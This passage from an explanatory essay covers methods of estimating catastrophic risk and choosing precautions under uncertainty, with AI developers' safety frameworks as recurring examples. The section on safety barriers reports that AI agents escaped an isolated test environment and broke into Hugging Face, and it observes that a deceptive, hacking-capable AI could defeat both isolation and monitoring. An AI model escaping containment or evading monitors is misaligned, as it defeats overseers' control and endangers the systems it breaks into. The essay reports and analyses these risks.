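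0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Assuming independence has made the attack look about a third as likely as it should.

*Bayesian networks* can represent such connections. They are diagrams of events and conditions joined by arrows, and each event or condition has a table giving its probability for every combination of the things that influence it. In this example, an arrow would run from "the system is good at this work" to each of the three steps. If the system failed an easy test, the analyst could lower the probability that it was good, which would lower the probabilities of all three steps.

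The tables grow quickly. An event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows, which experts would struggle to fill in sensibly. A standard network also can't include loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Some experts at the workshop doubted that very detailed models were worth building with such poor data, since the models' precision could be misleading.

Other researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method of fault trees and event trees that engineers use for reactors. Jackson and colleagues describe a version by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others that begins with a systematic search through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors then trace how each could lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues give the formula that Wisakanto's group suggests for likelihood:

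P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Assessors give broad bands instead of exact probabilities, which is more honest when their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Tests can help estimate the first term in the formula. The second term is a forecast of how people will use the technology, and a better formula doesn't make that forecast easier.

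### "State of the art"

These methods have begun to matter legally. Companies can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models promise to develop scenarios for each *systemic risk* (broadly, a large-scale danger from such models), then model and estimate the risk. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, for which they can use forecasts and surveys.

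Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling but doesn't define them. Experts don't agree on what they are either. Leaving the term open can be defended, since a method written into the code in 2025 might soon have been out of date. But two companies could follow the code in good faith, use different methods on similar systems and get results that nobody can compare.

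The usual way to choose between methods is to check their predictions. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the disasters that AI modellers worry about most haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, the result of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage could replace a guess about one step in a biological scenario, at least for AI systems from mid-2025, though it wouldn't help estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

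### Sixty-seven estimates

Researchers have been putting numbers on catastrophes for decades, with very uneven results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review that first appeared in 2019, examined 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods behind such claims on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and *uncertainty* is how well it handles what people don't know. *Accessibility* is how easily a small research group can use it, and *utility* is how much it helps with policy and communication. Here are some of their ratings:

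| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models based on past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
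| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are informal judgements, but they plausibly show that the easiest methods tend to be the least rigorous, which helps to explain why there are so many weak estimates. Beard and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. About 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion unsupported by a specific model, dataset or analytical argument.

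Even a clear method can give very different answers. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance that experiments on influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would escape further, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. The difference came from their inputs, including how much to allow for improvements in laboratory safety. Someone who saw only one of the results would not have known how much it depended on those inputs.

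Beard and colleagues were most critical of how people used the estimates. Researchers on existential risk often repeated weak figures when better ones were available. They widely cited, for example, a supervolcano eruption rate that many volcanologists considered too pessimistic. One researcher openly chose evidence that would keep an estimate of nuclear risk from looking "alarmist". Few people who offered personal estimates said how unsure they were, though a few hours of training can help people judge their own uncertainty much better.

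The review recommends structured discussion among experts, such as the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and answer again. Researchers have since used more structured methods for AI, including the 2022 tournament and the cybersecurity models. The tournament showed that better procedures can clarify why people disagree without resolving the disagreement.

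Beard and colleagues also praise climate scientists for reporting likelihood separately from confidence. A scientist can say that an outcome is unlikely and also that the evidence for this is poor. AI modellers would benefit from doing the same, because people tend to give too much weight to precise numbers, which Touzet and colleagues call *quantitative bias*.

### Using the numbers

Suppose two teams model the same kind of cyberattack. The first expects $63 million of damage a year. The second assumes 100 times as many attempts and expects $6.3 billion. They then compare two safeguards. One halves the chance that an attacker completes the third step, which halves the expected damage in both models. The other prevents a tenth of the attempts, which cuts the expected damage by a tenth in both. The teams can therefore agree on which safeguard is better without agreeing on the size of the risk.

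Jackson and colleagues argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. Agreement is more convincing when the models differ in important ways. If both teams assume that attackers never change their methods, they could both recommend a safeguard that attackers would easily get around, like the strong barriers at only one of two railway stations.

The models can also show where more evidence would help. If the chance of completing the first step is somewhere between 60% and 80%, that uncertainty can change the expected damage by only a third. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 300 to 30,000, the expected damage can vary by a factor of 100. The teams should then spend their money on studying attackers, even if another test of the AI would be easier to run.

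Regulators who want to set a maximum level of risk need an estimate of the total risk. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support a claim like that with extensive data on parts and past failures, but AI modellers have nothing comparable. Their models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so even with accurate inputs they usually give a minimum. If the legal limit were 1%, a sound minimum of 2% would show that a system broke the rule, but a minimum of 0.1% wouldn't show that it was safe enough.

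The total also matters for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price. If the better safeguard costs $100 million a year, the first team will reject it, because it would prevent only about $32 million of damage. The second team will want to buy it, because it would prevent more than $3 billion.

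## Choosing what to do without agreed probabilities

At $100 million a year, the better safeguard pays for itself only if the damage would otherwise exceed $200 million, and one team's estimate is above that figure and the other's is below it. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, both teams would buy it, because it would be worth the price on either estimate.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that a decision only sometimes needs a probability. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Baum also points out that officials often decide without such numbers, and are often more interested in what they can learn from an analysis than in its final figure. Few precautions have no downside, though, so people usually need at least a rough idea of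 how large a risk must be to justify one.

### Break-even probabilities

The *break-even probability* is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs 2 units and halves the chance of losing 1,000. If the original chance is p, the precaution saves on average

0.5 × p × 1,000 = 500p,

so it pays when 500p is more than 2, which means when p is above 0.4%.

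If experts' credible estimates run from 1% to 10%, the precaution saves between 5 and 50 units on average, and they can all support it. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, it saves between 0.5 and 50 units, and the experts with the lowest estimates have reason to oppose it. More research would then help only if it could move some estimates across the break-even point of 0.4%. A study that narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 5% would not resolve the disagreement, while one that raised the bottom of the range to 1% would let all the experts support the precaution.

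The break-even probability also depends on estimates. If the loss could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 units, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 4% to 0.04%. For a loss of 1,000 units, it rises from 0.4% to 2% if the precaution cuts the chance of the loss by a tenth instead of a half. An enormous imagined loss makes the break-even probability tiny, so people need to screen out unsupported possibilities before doing this arithmetic.

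### Three rules that disagree

Suppose a government has to decide what to do about a new technology that will turn out to be either harmless or dangerous. The numbers are invented, and a negative number is a loss.

| | If harmless | If dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 100 | −200 | 200 |
| Allow it with safeguards | 80 | −60 | 60 |
| Ban it | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under *maximin*, you choose the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are −200, −60 and 0, so the government should ban the technology.

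An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best one available. If the technology is harmless, a ban leaves the country 100 worse off than the best option. If it is dangerous, allowing it with safeguards leaves the country 60 worse off than a ban. Under *minimax regret*, the government should allow it with safeguards, because that option has the smallest maximum regret.

To compare expected values, the government needs a probability of danger, p. Allowing the technology without safeguards is worth 100 − 300p on average, and allowing it with safeguards is worth 80 − 140p. Allowing it without safeguards is best if p is below 12.5%, allowing it with safeguards is best from there to about 57%, and a ban is best above that. If every credible estimate is between 1% and 10%, the government should allow the technology without safeguards, so the three rules give three different answers.

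Maximin ignores probabilities and the benefits lost under a ban. A government that followed it would ban the technology even if the chance of danger were one in a billion and the benefit were a million units. Following maximin makes sense only if there is little to gain by taking the risk.

Minimax regret does account for missed benefits, but the option it selects can depend on another option that nobody chooses. Suppose the government finds a fourth option, which loses 100 if the technology is harmless and gains 100 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets for the four options are now 300, 160, 100 and 200. The ban has the smallest, so under this rule the government should switch from safeguards to a ban, although the payoffs of both are the same as before.

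Expected value avoids both problems but requires probabilities. If the estimates span a range, it gives a clear answer only when the same option has the highest expected value throughout, which wouldn't be true for a range of 1% to 30%. A cautious official could then judge each option by its lowest expected value across that range, which would be 10 for allowing the technology, 38 for allowing it with safeguards and 0 for a ban. None of these rules accounts for outcomes missing from the table.

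### Robust decision making

In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who used combat simulations to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Researchers at RAND later developed *robust decision making*, in which a model that can't predict the future helps people find the weaknesses in a plan. It works roughly like this:

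1. People agree on their goals, their options and what they don't know.
2. They propose a policy, and a computer runs it through thousands of futures with different combinations of the unknowns.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which the policy fails.
4. They revise the policy, often by adding measures that begin only if certain warning signs appear, and run it again.
5. People compare the costs and remaining weaknesses of the revised policies and choose one.

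The people involved don't have to agree on probabilities at the start. If they still disagree at the end, they can do a break-even calculation to find how likely the conditions for failure would have to be for them to choose differently.

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In a study completed in 2012, analysts combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures running to 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, more than 1,000 feet above sea level. The analysts found that the existing rules put this goal at risk if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million.

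The analysts then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, desalination and reuse of wastewater. In each simulation, new measures began when the reservoirs or recent flows fell below set levels. In the futures with declining supply, two packages did best at keeping Lake Mead from becoming critically low, and cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures did less well but had a narrower range of costs, from $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion. The states went ahead with measures they were unlikely to regret in any future. In a follow-up study, Evan Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow was around 30%, the packages would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes, such as water markets.

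However, the method tests only futures that somebody has specified. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities*, which also uses the Colorado basin, points out that which policy looks most robust could depend on the range analysts assume for each unknown and on whether they assume the unknowns vary independently. The Colorado analysts also had a good model of how water moves through the dams, but nobody has an equally good model of what people will do with a new weapon or a more capable AI system. People could still test a policy against a dozen written scenarios, but passing those tests would be much weaker evidence that it was robust.

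### The precautionary principle

The best-known general rule for uncertain dangers is the *precautionary principle*, which has several versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't specify which measures to take.

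The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature contains a strong version of the precautionary principle: activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not go ahead if people don't fully understand their potential harm. Some later versions require the people who want to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. If a regulator delays a drug for years of further tests, some patients avoid its side effects, but others die of the disease it would have treated. If a country closes its nuclear power stations, it may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

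That is a serious problem for the strong version, but philosophers have proposed narrower versions. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner defended using maximin when people have no reliable probabilities, the threat is realistic, the other options could lead to unacceptable results, and there is little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The ban in the table above fails the last condition because it might give up 100 units. A ban on creating mirror bacteria comes much closer to meeting it because chemists can get most of the benefits without a living mirror cell. Daniel Steel's version includes a consistency test, which requires people to judge the dangers of a precaution by the same standard of plausibility as the danger it is meant to prevent.

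Sunstein also accepted narrower precautionary principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms, provided that people consider the downsides of precautions. These principles avoid paralysis, though people can still disagree about whether a threat is realistic and how much they would give up to prevent it.

### Safety margins and barriers

A bridge built to carry two and a half times its expected load has a *safety factor* of 2.5. Hansson notes that the extra strength guards against heavy loads, weak materials, unforeseen accidents, mistakes in the theory and human error. Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the first two, but doing so for the other three is much harder.

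Engineers can set a safety margin for a bridge because they can load a beam until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable way to measure how close a model is to being dangerous. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for a buffer in its tests, so that a model that passed would still be below a dangerous threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024, according to Anthropic (2026), the company had found that its techniques couldn't predict this confidently, and it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

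Another approach is to use several safeguards, so that a later one may work if an earlier one fails for a reason nobody foresaw. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments but carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. More lifeboats would have helped regardless of why the ship sank.

OpenAI learned a similar lesson in July 2026. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now also monitors its most advanced models in most settings and trains them without live internet access.

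Extra barriers help less if one cause can defeat them all, like the flood that disabled both pumps. An AI system that is good enough at deception and hacking might get past both the isolation and the monitor.

### Reversibility and the value of waiting

A mistake does less harm if people can undo it. Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe that cleans polluted soil. If the microbe is harmless, it is worth 100 units, and if it is harmful, it will do 300 units of damage because nobody can recall it. The chance that it is harmful is 20%. Releasing it now is worth

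0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

A year of research would show whether the microbe is harmful, and the delay would reduce its value from 100 to 95. If the company waits and then releases only a harmless microbe, the plan is worth

0.8 × 95 = 76.

A company that considered only "release" and "never release" would choose to release and miss the best option. If the company could remove the microbe at the first sign of trouble, so that a harmful one would do only 10 units of damage, releasing it now would be worth 78, slightly more than waiting.

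The company can decide without knowing that the chance of harm is exactly 20%. Waiting is better if the chance is above about 1.6% when the release is permanent, or above about 33% when the company can reverse it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more.

Waiting for more evidence helps only if somebody does the research and it can answer the question. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug becomes available. Some decisions only look reversible. A research council can stop funding work on a mirror ribosome, but it can't make people forget a method they have already read.

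David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that, in the early years of the motor car, thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commission could hardly have foreseen suburbs built around driving, and by the time those existed, the people living in them could not easily do without cars.

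Collingridge advised making decisions that people can correct, and watching for signs that those decisions were wrong. This is sensible for cars, since a city can add a bus lane later. It is much less useful for a hazard such as an escaped mirror bacterium, where the first clear sign of a mistake might come too late to correct it.

### "If this capability, then these safeguards"

AI developers have tried to avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do if a danger appears. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's safety policy, quotes the usual form of such a *conditional commitment*: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary. People can accept this commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, X will arrive.

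Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By early 2026, 11 other companies had done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it put the required safeguards into effect in May 2025.

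Anthropic found it harder than expected to judge whether the "if" condition had been met. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

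The "then" part also became a problem. In 2023 Anthropic left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined because it knew too little about those models. By 2026 it had concluded that some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. This is another example of Collingridge's dilemma, this time within a single company and over less than three years.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", although its policy had always allowed for changes. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that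 a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. They think dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The new policy adds public safety goals and regular risk reports, which rely mostly on the company's own account.

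OpenAI's commitments faced a harder test that August, when the company said it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had released Astra by 4 September, when *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the launch.

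OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It had good reasons to do so after the break-in, but a promise is less binding if the company can change it just as the condition comes true. Still, the threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These cases are good evidence that conditional commitments can slow a company down, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards are adequate.

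Laws can make such promises harder to abandon. California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all draw on the companies' frameworks. But California lets each developer choose its own thresholds, including lenient ones.

A shared threshold would reduce developers' fear of falling behind. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Developers use different test data, and a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without any change in its perplexity. No other developer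 had publicly agreed to the proposal when he made it.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they present *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main answer to catastrophic risks. This fits Baum's point that the chance of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event becomes as well as on whether it happens. For example, a hospital with good backups may survive an attack that would close another for a month.

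Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), compares resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would need ever tighter controls on what people can publish, and a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could still make those controls ineffective. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience by paying people to report software flaws, helping schools and hospitals test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

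They point out that software has been better than people at finding some kinds of flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because the tools were freely available to them too. This is encouraging, but those tools couldn't plan and carry out a whole attack. Astra, which came out a few months after the essay, can do much more of the work an attack requires. Defenders can use Astra too, but a small hospital may take months to fix a flaw that an attacker needs only hours to exploit.

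Resilience also works badly against some hazards. Hospitals and warning systems might do little to stop mirror bacteria, so it would be much better to prevent anyone from making them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires many agencies and businesses to work together, which the American government isn't good at. Prevention and resilience can also support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and a few months' delay helps far more if people spend it repairing their systems.

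### If the feared use never comes

People who take precautions should also consider what they lose if the harm they fear never happens. In the table above, banning a harmless technology loses 100 units, while adding safeguards loses 20. The company that waits a year to release its harmless microbe loses 5. The owners of a bridge pay for the extra steel even if no lorry ever comes near the weight limit.

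A conditional commitment requires little beyond testing until the specified capability appears. After that, the developer must pay for safeguards even if no one would have misused the model. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. Users also lose the benefits of a model while it is delayed.

Spending on resilience has to come early, but much of it is useful even if the feared attack never happens. Fixing software flaws also keeps out ordinary criminals, and a system that detects engineered diseases can also detect natural ones. However, some defences are useful only against the feared attack, and governments can waste money on them.

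These differences can change the break-even probability. The precaution at the start of this section cost 2 units and was worth buying if the chance of the loss was above 0.4%. Suppose people can instead wait to buy it until a capability appears, which has a 25% chance of happening, and testing for the capability costs 0.1. The average cost is then 0.6, and the break-even probability falls to 0.12%, provided the tests detect the capability in time. If the precaution is instead a resilience measure that costs 2 but brings 1.6 units of everyday benefits, its net cost is 0.4 and the break-even probability is 0.08%. Experts whose estimates range from 0.1% to 10% could all support the resilience measure, even though they couldn't agree on the original precaution.
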